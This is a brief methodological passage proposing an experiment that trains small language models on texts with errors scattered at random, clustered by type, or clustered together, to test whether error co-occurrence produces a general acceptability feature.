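Finding that different types of error cluster in the same documents would not show that this clustering causes models to learn a general acceptability feature. A researcher could test this by training small models on three versions of the same text, each with the same number of errors. The first version would scatter the errors at random, the second would concentrate each type in its own documents, and the third would concentrate all types in the same documents. If co-occurrence produces a general feature, a direction that transfers between error types should be strongest in the third model.
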